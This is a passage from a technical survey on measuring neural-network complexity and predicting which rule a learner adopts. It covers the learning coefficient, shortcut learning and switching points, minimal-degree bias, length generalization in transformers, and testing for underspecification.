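Urdshals and colleagues tested this relationship on Pythia, a family of open language models with checkpoints saved throughout training, using models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each checkpoint, they found the smallest number of rounding values that kept the rise in loss within 0.5. This number increased linearly with the estimated LLC over much of training, with an R² of at least 0.98 (1 would be a perfect fit). Other limits on the rise in loss gave similar curves.

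The fits leave out some checkpoints that did not lie on the line. Both quantities also tend to rise during training, and any two quantities that rise steadily will correlate. A more demanding test would compare networks that are at the same stage of training but differ in complexity for some other reason.

The relationship was weaker with other kinds of compression. With factorisation, the fraction of parameters a model needed mostly rose with the LLC, but for the 6.9-billion-parameter model it levelled off late in training. Adding the same amount of random noise to every weight gave no clear relationship, probably because the weights change in size during training. Removing attention heads gave results too irregular to compare with the LLC.

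The absolute values are a bigger problem. The estimated LLCs were in the hundreds, even for models with billions of weights. With a tolerance of 0.5, log2(1/ε) is 1, so the formula implies that an entire language model could be compressed to a few hundred bits. Part of the discrepancy may come from the formula, which applies to very small tolerances and compares volumes without checking that the rounding cell fits inside the region. Urdshals and colleagues also consider the estimates themselves unrealistic. For now, the LLC of a large model is useful for comparing checkpoints of that model under identical sampler settings, but a statement such as "this model has a complexity of 300" has little meaning.

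### Structure and noise for a limited observer

A network may also store more information because its data contain more to learn. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* divides the information in a dataset into structure and noise for an observer with limited computing time. It selects, from all programs that run within the time limit, the one that gives the shortest two-part message, made up of the program and the data encoded with it. The length of the program is the dataset's epiplexity, which measures structure, and the expected length of the encoded data is the time-bounded entropy, which measures noise.

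The time limit matters for data such as the output of a good pseudorandom number generator. A short program produces this output, so the output has low Kolmogorov complexity. But an observer without the generator's starting value can't find the pattern in a realistic time. For that observer, the output is almost entirely noise and has almost no epiplexity.

Since nobody can search through all programs, the paper uses neural networks. Its quick estimate of the program's length is the area between a network's loss curve and its final loss, which is the regret from prequential coding. If the loss starts 4 bits per token above its final value and falls in a straight line over a million tokens, the estimate is 2 million bits. The paper repeats this for different model sizes and amounts of training, and keeps the combination with the shortest total message within the computing budget. The area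 is not a strict bound on the program's length. Requential coding gives a more rigorous figure but takes 2 to 10 times as long. The quick estimate is usually several times larger than the requential one, although the two rank datasets similarly.

In one experiment, transformers learned from chess games recorded in two formats. One listed the moves and then the final position, which follows mechanically from the moves. The other gave the final position first, so the network had to work out how the game might have reached it. The position-first format had higher epiplexity and entropy. After further training on new tasks, the two networks solved chess puzzles about equally well, but the position-first network was clearly better at judging which side was ahead and by how much. Better transfer came with more information in the weights here, unlike in the grokking experiments, where generalisation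 came with less. The paper warns that epiplexity measures how much structure a network has learned, regardless of whether a new task needs it.

### Simple, but which rule?

All these measurements use the loss on a particular dataset, usually the training data or similar data. Weights that affect only the answers to unfamiliar inputs therefore add nothing to the measured complexity. Consider a model with one adjustable number c that predicts x + c(x−4)(x−8)(x−11), trained only on the inputs 4, 8 and 11 with the answers 4, 8 and 11. Every value of c fits perfectly, so V(ε) is 1 at any tolerance and λ is 0. Both values indicate the lowest possible complexity, even though c affects the answer to every other input. A compression test would also miss this effect, since rounding c would not change the loss. Anyone who compresses a network should therefore check its answers on shifted data too.

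The LLC also depends on the architecture, much as program length depends on the programming language. Lau and colleagues describe a model that mixes a simple function f₁ with a random lookup table f₂ in the proportions w⁸ and 1 − w⁸. Near w = 0, where the model computes the lookup table, the squared error grows as w¹⁶, so λ is 1/16. Near w = 1, where it computes the simple function, λ is 1/2. The lookup table is therefore the simpler solution for this model as measured by the LLC. They consider the example contrived, but it shows that a low LLC does not prove that the program is short.

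The LLC can still help predict which of two known rules a learner will favour. If two solutions fit equally well, Bayesian learning favours the one with the lower LLC by odds of roughly n^Δλ, where n is the number of data points and Δλ is the difference between their LLCs. With 10,000 data points and a difference of 1, the odds are about 10,000 to 1. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning and does not apply directly to gradient descent.

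*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) tested the prediction on networks trained by gradient descent to recognise correctly nested brackets. In the training data, every string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets was also correctly nested, so a network could succeed either by checking the nesting or by counting brackets. The 100 networks averaged 31 per cent accuracy on strings with equal numbers but incorrect nesting, and most of them were counting.

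Wang and Murfet then added strings that were correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end. Both rules reject these strings. Adding them raised the LLC of nesting networks and barely changed that of counting networks. All 100 networks retrained on the new data learned to count, and average accuracy fell to 0.4 per cent. A second set of strings was meant to raise the LLC of counting networks, but it lowered the LLC of both kinds, and that of nesting networks more. Average accuracy rose to 49.7 per cent, which is consistent with the change in relative LLC.

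This is good evidence that relative LLCs affect which rule a small network learns. But Wang and Murfet could interpret the LLCs only because they already knew, from the networks' answers to the badly nested strings, which networks were counting.

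## Predicting when a learner will rely on a shortcut

In the bracket experiment, counting was a shortcut, meaning a rule that fits the training data, is simpler than the intended rule and fails when the data shift. The strings that exposed it differed from the training data only in separating two properties, equal numbers and correct nesting, that had always occurred together. Many failures under distribution shift happen this way, and predicting them requires working out which of the two properties the learner will rely on.

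### Birds on the wrong background

Much of the worry that a simplicity preference selects unreliable features comes from *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020). It used datasets in which each of several features was enough to determine the label. A single straight cut separated the classes on one feature, while on the others the classes alternated in five or seven bands. Networks used only the simplest feature. Shuffling its values among the test examples reduced performance to chance, while shuffling all the others, up to 249 of them, had no effect. The networks kept using the simplest feature even when it was right only 95 per cent of the time and the complex ones were always right. When the simplest feature was absent, the same networks learned the complex ones and scored 100 per cent.

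*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. In training, 95 per cent of each kind of bird appeared on the matching background, as *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A fine-tuned image network classified every training image correctly and averaged 97.3 per cent accuracy on new images, but its accuracy was 60.0 per cent on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. A much stronger penalty on the weights lowered that worst-case accuracy to 21.3 per cent.

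### Model cost against fit

These experiments show that networks can rely on a shortcut, but they give no way to calculate when. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, supply a calculation. They treat the network as a compressor that chooses, from the available rules p, the one with the smallest value of

L(p) + N × D(p).

L(p) is the model cost, the number of bits needed to describe the rule. N is the number of training examples. D(p) is the excess data cost, the average number of extra bits per label from using p instead of the true distribution. This is the two-part code from the coin example, averaged over possible datasets, with a constant left out.

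For a simple shortcut, D follows from how often the shortcut fails. If the background gives the right answer in 95 per cent of cases and the bird always does, relying on the background costs

0.05 log2(1/0.05) + 0.95 log2(1/0.95) ≈ 0.29 bits

per example. Over the 4,795 waterbirds images, that comes to about 1,370 bits. So a rule that looks at the bird wins only if describing it takes at most 1,370 bits more than describing the rule for backgrounds. Memorising the exceptions doesn't help the shortcut, because a list of which images are exceptions takes about as many bits as it saves. It does allow a network to reach perfect training accuracy while still relying on the background for new images.

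Take two rules, where rule 1 is cheaper to describe and rule 2 fits better. Their totals are equal when L₁ + N D₁ = L₂ + N D₂, so the switching point is

N* = (L₂ − L₁) / (D₁ − D₂).

Below N* the learner uses rule 1, and above it rule 2.

Suppose a learner is trained on images from several environments, such as hospitals, and the label depends partly on features whose meaning varies between hospitals. The learner could adopt one of three rules. A shortcut uses one easy feature and ignores the differences between hospitals. The intended rule uses only features that mean the same thing in every hospital. An environment-specific rule identifies the hospital an image came from and adjusts its answer, which fits the training data best but may fail at a new hospital.

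| Rule | Model cost (bits) | Excess cost per example | Total, N = 1,000 | Total, N = 10,000 | Total, N = 100,000 | Total, N = 1,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortcut | 200 | 0.30 | 500 | 3,200 | 30,200 | 300,200 |
| Intended | 2,000 | 0.05 | 2,050 | 2,500 | 7,000 | 52,000 |
| Environment-specific | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |

The learner switches from the shortcut to the intended rule at 1,800/0.25 = 7,200 examples, and from the intended rule to the environment-specific one at 18,000/0.05 = 360,000. More data therefore helps at first but can hurt later.

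The range in between, where the learner uses the intended rule, can also vanish. At 66,000 examples, the shortcut and the environment-specific rule each need 20,000 bits in total. If the intended rule took more than 16,700 bits to describe, its total at that point would be higher than theirs, and the learner would switch directly from one unreliable rule to the other.

### Digits, colours and watermarks

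Marty and colleagues tested the theory on a version of Colored MNIST, a set of tinted handwritten digits. The network had to decide whether a digit was 5 or more. In the first of two environments, low digits were green and high digits were red, and in the second the colours were reversed.

In one scenario, three quarters of the images came from one environment, so colour alone gave the right answer 75 per cent of the time, while the shape of the digit always did. In the other scenario, the environments were equally common, so colour alone was useless. The experimenters also flipped 15 per cent of the labels and coloured each image to match its flipped label, which limited a network that used only the digit's shape to 85 per cent accuracy. The right-hand column of pixels in each image carried a watermark, one of 50 random patterns belonging to the image's environment. A network that memorised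 all 100 patterns could identify the environment, interpret the colour accordingly and get every label right.

To estimate a feature's model cost, Marty and colleagues made a dataset with everything except that feature shuffled, and measured the regret from prequential coding on it. A feature is simple in this sense if the network learns it from few examples. They measured the data cost as each network's loss on held-out images from the original mixture. They also included partly trained networks as candidates, since a network that recognises only the rough shapes of digits has a lower model cost and a worse fit.

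They then trained ordinary networks on the full data at many sample sizes. To measure reliance on a feature, they shuffled it across the test images and recorded the drop in accuracy. The observed switching point was the sample size at which shuffling one feature began to reduce accuracy more than shuffling the other.

The networks switched from colour to digit in the first scenario and from digit to watermark in the second, both close to the predicted points. Making colour less reliable made the first switch happen earlier, and adding watermark patterns delayed the second. Across all the configurations, predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The points also lay near the line of equality, which is evidence against the predictions all being too low by the same factor, an error that cannot be detected from the correlation alone.

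Measuring simplicity by ease of learning does not make the prediction circular, because ease of learning is measured in networks that each had only one useful feature, and the prediction is about networks that had more than one.

### Where the calculation could fail

The theory assumes that each candidate rule uses a separate set of features, so it predicts an abrupt switch. Real networks switched gradually, probably because a network near the switching point can rely partly on each feature. Measuring each feature separately may also underestimate how hard it is to learn, because a strong shortcut can suppress the learning of the intended feature, as *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proved.

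The task was partly artificial, and the network was small, with two hidden layers of 256 units. The experimenters chose such an easy problem because each estimate of a model cost requires training many networks from scratch. The estimates also apply only to the learner used to produce them. Changing the optimiser can change which feature a network learns first, so it requires new estimates.

The results of Shah and colleagues may fit this account, even though their networks kept using a feature that was 95 per cent accurate when they had enough data to learn a perfect one. The simple feature settled the label in 90 per cent of the examples and gave no information in the other 10 per cent, so relying on it added only 0.1 bits per example to the code length. If a complex feature took 5,000 more bits to describe, the learner would switch to it at 50,000 examples, even though a network without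 the simple feature could learn the complex one from far fewer. Nobody has measured these code lengths in that experiment, so this explanation is a conjecture.

A more basic doubt is whether the term N × D(p) should grow in proportion to the data. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) reports slower growth in small transformers. In one task, the transformer saw coloured balls drawn from one of a fixed set of urns and had to predict the next ball. It could memorise the training urns, which gave the lowest training loss, or estimate the proportions from the draws it had just seen, which also works for new urns. The transformers often started by estimating the proportions and later switched to memorising, much like the second switch in the invented case.

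Their formula for the switching point is

N* = (C / γG)^(1/(1−α)),

where N counts training steps, C is the difference in complexity, G is the difference in loss, and α and γ are fitted constants. If α were 0.5, doubling C would quadruple N*, whereas the simpler formula only doubles it. With three fitted constants, one of them inside C, the theory reproduced the transformers' predictions very closely. But the constants came from trained transformers, so using the formula in advance requires some earlier training runs on a similar problem.

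It is also unclear whether compression is the cause. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, studied a similar transition and attributed it to how fast different parts of the network learn, not to a limit on how much it can memorise. The two explanations are hard to separate when a feature's complexity is measured by how slowly the network learns it. The difference hardly matters for forecasting with a fixed learner, but it would matter for applying the same complexity measurements to another optimiser.

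### Moving the switching points

The formula predicts the effect of changing the data or the starting network. The table applies several such changes to the invented case, one at a time.

| Change | Switch to the intended rule | Switch away from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7,200 | 360,000 |
| The shortcut fails in 20 per cent of cases instead of 5 | 2,700 | 360,000 |
| The shortcut never fails in training | Never | Never |
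| Environments are harder to tell apart (40,000 bits) | 7,200 | 760,000 |
| Pretraining cuts the intended rule to 500 bits | 1,200 | 390,000 |
| Pretraining also cuts the environment-specific rule to 5,000 bits | 1,200 | 90,000 |

Adding exceptions to the shortcut is the most dependable change, because it directly increases the extra bits per example needed to encode the labels using the shortcut. Some standard test datasets contain very few exceptions. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) reports that they make up 5 per cent of waterbirds, 0.5 per cent of BFFHQ and none of ImageNet-9. At 0.5 per cent, the shortcut needs 0.045 extra bits per example, so overcoming the same difference in model description length takes about six times as much data as at 5 per cent. With no exceptions, no amount of data from the same source will overcome that difference.

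Counting the exceptions more heavily in training has a similar effect. When Sagawa and colleagues trained the waterbirds network to minimise the loss on its worst group, with the same strong weight penalty, accuracy on that group rose from 21.3 to 84.6 per cent. This method requires knowing which group each training image belongs to.

Collecting data from more places is less dependable, because it can break an old correlation but can also create a new one between the source and the label. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, trained networks to detect diseases in chest X-rays from one hospital, then added X-rays from a second hospital that was also in the test. Accuracy on the worst group fell in 43 per cent of cases. The figure was 51 per cent when they kept the total number of images fixed, so the new source caused the drop, not the extra images. Disease rates differed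 between hospitals, and the networks could recognise a hospital from marks in the image, which gave them a new shortcut. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), fine-tuning vision-language models on more kinds of misleading correlation raised accuracy on kinds they had not seen but lowered it on ordinary images.

Marty and colleagues point out that limiting the amount of data can protect against the environment-specific rule. This is risky unless both switching points are known, because a smaller dataset may also lead the learner back to the shortcut.

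They also suggest that pretraining makes the intended rule easier to adopt, and evidence from language models supports this. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pretrained versions of the language model RoBERTa on between 1 million and 1 billion words and compared them with the published model, which had seen about 30 billion. They fine-tuned each on sentences that fitted both a surface rule, such as "contains the word *the*", and a grammatical one, such as "the main verb ends in *-ing*". Models with more pretraining needed fewer counterexamples, at most 1 per cent of the data, to adopt the grammatical rule. Even models with little pretraining could represent the grammatical features but preferred the surface ones, so pretraining mainly made the grammatical rule easier to adopt relative to the surface rule.

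Results for image models are less encouraging. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, tinted ImageNet photographs so that the tint matched the label in training but not afterwards. Pretrained networks were hardly more robust than networks trained from scratch. One possible reason is that pretraining also makes tints easy to detect. Another is that ImageNet has over a million images, enough for fit to outweigh any reduction in model complexity. Changing the data worked much better. Fine-tuning a pretrained network on 64 carefully balanced photographs gave a more robust classifier of hair colour than fine-tuning on all of CelebA, which has more than 160,000.

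### Estimating them before deployment

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, offer a template for making this prediction for pretrained models. They made 20 small datasets for judging whether a sentence is grammatical, each pairing an intended feature, such as agreement between subject and verb, with a shortcut, such as the presence of a particular word. They measured the prequential code length of each feature, then fine-tuned models with different shares of counterexamples. The shorter the intended feature's code was relative to the shortcut's, the fewer counterexamples a model needed to become nearly perfect. The rank correlation between this relative shortness and the share of counterexamples needed was −0.82 for the language model BERT and −0.67 for T5. When the intended feature had the shorter code, models adopted it without any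 counterexamples.

Someone preparing a system for use could follow the same steps:

1. List the candidate rules. For text, the method in *UNMASK* (2026) has a language model propose surface patterns as expressions that a computer can check on every example.
2. Count how often each shortcut fails in the training data, which gives its excess cost.
3. Make a dataset for each feature in which nothing else predicts the label, and measure the regret of the actual learner, starting from the actual pretrained weights.
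4. Calculate the switching points and compare them with the size of the training set.

If the third step takes too many resources, a rougher method is to measure how well a simple classifier can read each feature from the untrained network. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) found that networks tend to favour the feature that is easiest to read. This method ranks the features but doesn't give a switching point.

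The list of candidate shortcuts is the weakest part of the prediction because it can miss some. Waterbirds was built around one shortcut, but *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found a second, which is to always answer "landbird". That rule is right for more than three quarters of the training images and has a very short description.

The second switching point is also harder to estimate than the first, because calculating it involves dividing by a small number. In the invented case, if the intended rule's excess cost were 0.03 instead of 0.05, the second switch would move from 360,000 examples to 600,000. If it were 0.07, the switch would move to 257,000. The first switch would stay between about 6,700 and 7,800. A training set of 50,000 is well inside the range where the intended rule wins, but the estimate is too uncertain to tell whether that rule still wins at 300,000.

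## Predicting behaviour on inputs unlike any in training

When new inputs lie wholly outside the training data, there may be no switching point to calculate, and a forecast depends on knowing which rule the learner prefers among those that fit the training data. For a few kinds of network with binary inputs, researchers can identify that rule exactly.

### The fit of least degree

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, studied networks that see every input in one part of a domain and none in the rest. Each input is a list of values, all either +1 or −1. Any function of such a list equals a weighted sum of products of the inputs:

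f(x) = Σ c_T × (product of the x_i with i in T),

where T runs over all subsets of the inputs. This is the function's Fourier expansion. The coefficient c_T is the average, over all possible inputs, of f(x) times the product for T. The degree of a term is the number of inputs multiplied in it.

Take the majority vote of three voters. It agrees with voter 1 on six of the eight possible ballots, so the coefficient of x₁ is (6 − 2)/8 = ½. It agrees with the product x₁x₂x₃ only on the two unanimous ballots, so that coefficient is (2 − 6)/8 = −½. The full expansion is

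majority = ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃).

Now suppose voters 1 and 2 never both vote −1 in the training data. At least one of them is always +1, so (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) = 0, and multiplying out gives x₁x₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1. Substituting this into the cubic term gives

½(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃).

This function matches majority on all six ballots in the training data, but it has no cubic term. At (−1, −1, +1) it gives +1, where majority gives −1. At (−1, −1, −1) it gives −3, which has the right sign. The sign of its output matches voter 3's vote unless voters 1 and 2 both vote +1, in which case the sign is positive.

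Abbe and colleagues rank functions by their degree profile, which lists the sum of squared coefficients at each degree, starting with the highest degree. Of two profiles, the lower one has the smaller entry at the first place where they differ. Majority has the profile (¼, 0, ¾, 0) and the quadratic has (0, ½, 1½, 0), so the quadratic ranks lower even though the total of its squared coefficients is larger. Exactly one function that fits the data has the lowest profile, because if two tied, their average would also fit and would rank lower.

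### Which networks choose it

The most general proof concerns random-feature models, in which the first layer keeps its random starting weights and gradient descent trains only the output weights. As in linear regression, training from zero finds the fit whose trained weights have the smallest sum of squares. With d inputs, the random units represent a term of degree k so weakly that producing it requires output weights with a sum of squares of order d^k, so in this model a small norm means a low degree. With 15 inputs, for example, a cubic term requires a sum of squares roughly 15 times as large as a quadratic term does.

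The theorem assumes that the target depends on only a few of the inputs, and it applies in the limit of very many inputs and units. It also requires a suitable activation function. With units that square their input, degree 1 has no priority over degree 2, and with ReLU units the preference takes a weaker form.

Abbe and colleagues also proved the result for two kinds of linear network, but only for linear targets with one input fixed at +1 throughout training. If the starting weights are small enough, the trained network's output barely depends on the fixed input.

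For transformers, the evidence is experimental. An encoder-only transformer, which processes all its inputs at once, was trained to compute x₁x₂, the product of two of its 15 inputs, on data in which those two were never both −1. It learned a function very close to x₁ + x₂ − 1, which matches the product on the training data but gives −3 instead of +1 when both inputs are −1. Ordinary multilayer networks learned a mixture that kept part of the x₁x₂ term.

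Small changes to the transformer could remove the preference. Abbe and colleagues let each position attend only to earlier positions and removed the position information. They trained this version on the product of the first two of 16 inputs. With the first input fixed at +1, the network put 55 per cent of the weight on the product and 45 per cent on the lower-degree alternative. With the second input fixed instead, it put almost none on the product. Restoring the position information reduced the product's weight in the first case from 55 to 17 per cent.

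### More than two values

The preference is less reliable when inputs can take other values. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen for non-Boolean Functions*, trained a transformer to multiply two numbers, each −1, 0 or 1, using only examples in which at least one of them was 1. The lowest-degree fit is again x₁ + x₂ − 1. The transformer instead came close to

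½(x₁ + x₂ − x₁² + x₁x₂ − x₂² + x₁²x₂²),

which has degree 4. On these inputs, that polynomial equals the smaller of the two numbers, as one can check on all nine pairs. It fits the training data because multiplying by 1 and taking the minimum with 1 both return the other number. The transformer may well have preferred something simple in another description language.

| Unseen pair | True product | Lowest-degree fit | What the transformer learned (approximately) |
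| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| (0, −1) | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | −3 | −1 |

With a learning rate ten times lower, the network had still not converged after 6 million steps, but it was not approaching the lowest-degree fit.

Pushkin and colleagues proved that random-feature models learn a fit of lowest degree for any real-valued inputs, provided the random weights are extremely small and the activation function is a suitable polynomial. If several fits share the lowest degree, the theorem does not determine which one the model learns. With random weights of the usual size, a model can fail to learn the lowest-degree fit even when that fit is a constant. For example, one such model, trained to output 1 on data where x₁ was always 1, tends towards ⅖x₁ + ⅗, which gives −0.2 when x₁ is −2. The original result carries over if the values are encoded as evenly spaced points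 on a circle in the complex plane, of which +1 and −1 are the two-point case.

### Longer sequences

The most studied case is length generalization, in which a model trained on short sequences is tested on longer ones. A preference for low-degree polynomials explains one well-known failure, on parity, which is the product of all the entries in a list of +1s and −1s. Suppose there are three entries and the training data contain at most one −1. The lowest-degree polynomial that fits these data is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2, which correctly gives 1 for no −1s and −1 for one. For two and three −1s it gives −3 and −5, but the correct values are +1 and −1.

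*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) proposed a measure designed for transformers. Zhou and colleagues wrote programs in RASP-L, a small language in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. A line can change every token separately, or collect information from earlier tokens that meet some condition, as attention does. RASP-L does not allow loops, and the only arithmetic it allows on positions is comparing them and adding or subtracting one.

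*What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn? A Study in Length Generalization* uses a working model in which a transformer learns the shortest RASP-L program that fits its training data. It conjectures that the transformer will tend to extrapolate to longer inputs if one short program solves the task at every length and the training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program. The paper tests this on small transformers trained from scratch.

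| Task | Did they have a short program? | Result on longer sequences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counting from one number to another | Yes | Near perfect at length 150 after training up to 60 |
| Copying symbols that are all different | Yes | Perfect at 50 after training up to 40 |
| Copying a string of two repeating symbols | No | Failed at 50 |
| Addition, usual format | No | No better than chance at five or more extra tokens |
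| Addition, answer reversed and digits labelled | Yes | Most runs perfect at 50 digits after training beyond 40 |
| Parity, answer only | No | No better than chance at five or more extra tokens |
| Parity, with a running total written out | Yes | All runs perfect at 50 after training up to 40 |

The two copying tasks show why the language matters. If all the symbols differ, the model can find the last symbol it wrote in the original string and output whatever follows it there. If symbols repeat, that search finds several places, and choosing the right one takes arithmetic on positions.

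The list of successes and failures is only moderate evidence, because failing to write a short program does not prove that none exists. The reformatted tasks are better evidence, since Zhou and colleagues designed the changes to shorten the program. They also predicted that a change requiring a longer program would lower accuracy, and tested this on the task of finding the most common symbol in a string. They added written working that looks natural to people but needs a longer program, and accuracy on longer strings fell.

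One experiment tested whether program length or degree better predicts how a transformer generalises. The task was to output 1 only if all 20 bits were 1. In training, the last five bits were always 1 and at most one of the others was 0. The lowest-degree function that fits this data ignores the last five bits because they never vary, so it outputs 1 when the only 0 is among them. A one-line RASP-L program checks every bit for a 0, so it outputs 0. The trained transformer correctly output 0 on every such test.

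Abbe and colleagues reply that this is a boundary case, because all 20 inputs matter. In their test with four-bit parity and one bit fixed, a transformer nearly recovered the true function when there were no irrelevant inputs, but moved to the lowest-degree fit once they added a few. Their reply is plausible, but the two groups used different tasks and architectures, so it's still unclear where one measure stops predicting behaviour and the other starts. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) also suggests that a task may be hard to learn even if a short program solves it, because a large transformer with random weights mixes many computations together.

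### How long the training sequences must be

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) turned the conjecture into a theorem about an idealised learner. For each maximum length n, the learner picks, from the transformers that are right on all inputs up to length n/2, one whose penalty is as low as possible. The penalty covers the number of layers and heads, numerical precision, the size of the weights and attention between distant positions.

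Huang and colleagues proved that, for a certain class of functions, this learner is eventually right on all inputs up to length n. They identified members of the class using C-RASP, a language whose programs count earlier tokens of particular kinds and compare the counts, as in "more a's than b's so far". The theory matched the successes and failures of real transformers on a range of tasks. However, ordinary training does not minimise this penalty, and the guarantee could take effect only at impractical lengths.

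How long the training strings must be depends on the description language. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) analyses a learner that sees every string up to some length and picks the simplest rule that fits. One way to measure a rule's simplicity is by the number of states it needs in a finite automaton, a machine that reads one symbol at a time and remembers only its current state. By that measure, learning a rule with c states requires strings of length up to 2c − 2. Parity takes two states, so the seven strings of at most two bits are enough. Transformers fail on the same task after far more training because parity, though simple for an automaton, is awkward for a transformer to compute.

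For some description languages, no algorithm can calculate a sufficient length from the size of the rule. Chen and colleagues proved that this length can be calculated exactly when an algorithm can decide whether two descriptions define the same rule. Given a sufficient length, an algorithm could decide this by comparing the two rules on every string up to that length. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no algorithm can decide whether two C-RASP programs define the same rule when programs may have depth two or more, and extends the result to the transformers that match them. Particular tasks can still have a known sufficient length. If the transformer does all its arithmetic at a fixed precision, as real hardware does, a general bound exists but can grow exponentially with the size of the program.

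Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, bounded the error rate on longer strings using both the length and the number of training strings. For two fixed-precision transformers of given sizes, there is a length C such that if they agree on all strings of up to C symbols, they agree on all strings. If the training data are N random strings of up to K symbols from an alphabet of s symbols, the error rate on random longer strings is at most a constant divided by N × a, where a is the probability of at least C successes in K independent trials, each with a 1/s chance of success.

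Suppose C is 10 and there are two symbols. With K = 9, a is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee. With K = 10, a is 1/1,024. With K = 20, a is 0.59, so the same guarantee takes about 1/600 as many strings as with K = 10. Doubling K again raises a only to nearly 1. Having more strings can't make up for their being much shorter than C, and extra length beyond about 2C helps little.

Experiments by Henry and colleagues supported the claim that a few long strings can work better than many short ones with the same total number of symbols. However, their formula for C grows so quickly with model and vocabulary size that it gives no usable length for a large language model. The guarantee also averages over random strings, so a model could satisfy it and still fail on rare ones.

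### Hiding the text a shortcut needs

Another approach is to change what the model reads. The recursive language models of Yang and colleagues solve each subproblem in a fresh context, so a long problem can consist of short, familiar pieces. They define a shortcut as any rule that fits the whole training domain and has a shorter description than the intended rule.

In the first example, the intended rule accepts strings of one or more 0s followed by the same number of 1s. The training data are all strings of up to four symbols, of which only 01 and 0011 fit the rule. A rule that lists those two strings fits the data perfectly and can be shorter than one that checks the pattern, but it rejects 000111. Training on longer strings would eventually solve this, because the list would grow until it was longer than the general rule, which stays the same length.

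Longer examples would not help in the second case, which uses graphs. Two marked points lie exactly opposite each other on one ring in the positive examples, and on separate rings in the negative ones. Testing whether the points are connected gives the right answer on these examples for rings of every size, but the wrong answer when the marked points are neighbours on one ring.

Hiding the surrounding text has the same effect as giving infinite description length to every rule that needs it. Yang and colleagues proved that if a model that reads the whole text has found a rule shorter than any that fits using the subproblems alone, that rule must get at least one training subproblem wrong when the subproblem appears by itself. Otherwise it would fit using the subproblems alone, which no rule that short can do.

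They then planted shortcuts in arithmetic problems with one-digit answers. In one version, the shortcut was to copy a value from deep in the working. On test problems where that value no longer predicted the answer, the whole-text model's accuracy fell from 100 per cent to 7 per cent, and it gave the planted value in 92.7 per cent of cases. The recursive model's accuracy on the same problems was 87.3 per cent. Across six versions, the whole-text model followed the shortcut in 70 to 99 per cent of test cases. The experimenters had therefore predicted most of its wrong answers, as well as the drop in accuracy.

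Without planted shortcuts, the recursive model scored 99.3 per cent and the whole-text model 24.5 per cent on problems whose working was 1.25 to 1.5 times the training limit. Beyond five times the limit, the recursive model fell to 76.4 per cent because some subproblems were longer than any in training. Its guarantee covers only subproblems it has already seen, placed in new surroundings. The model can also still use a shortcut inside a subproblem, so if asked to recognise 000111, it could still rely on the list of two strings.

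### Stating the preference so that it can fail

The claim that this network prefers simple rules is too vague to tell us its output on the ballot (−1, −1, +1), because majority and its quadratic rival are each simple under some measure. If we claim instead that the network picks the fit with the lowest degree profile, that implies an output of +1, and one query can show that the claim is wrong.

We also need to know where such a statement applies. A proof establishes this for random-feature models, but for a transformer someone has to test the actual architecture and input encoding together, because adding the value 0 or changing what each position can attend to was enough to change the rule the model learned.

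The program-length conjecture covers more realistic tasks, but its measure is harder to use because finding the shortest RASP-L program is probably intractable. It gives a definite prediction only when someone has written out the competing programs. The planted-shortcut experiments require only two candidate rules, a reason to think one is shorter for this learner, and inputs on which the rules give different answers. That is probably as much as anyone can currently state in advance for a large language model.

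## Testing which rule a trained model follows

A forecast of which rule a learner prefers can be wrong, so an auditor has to test the trained model. The usual held-out test can't show which rule the model follows, because the competing rules give the same answers on it. The auditor has to list the rules that the training data allow, find inputs on which those rules give different answers, and record the model's answers to them. Retraining the model then shows whether the result was due to chance. The auditor's report should name the rules that no test ruled out.

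### Equal scores, different behaviour

A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained an image classifier, ResNet-50, on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, it averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on corrupted ones.

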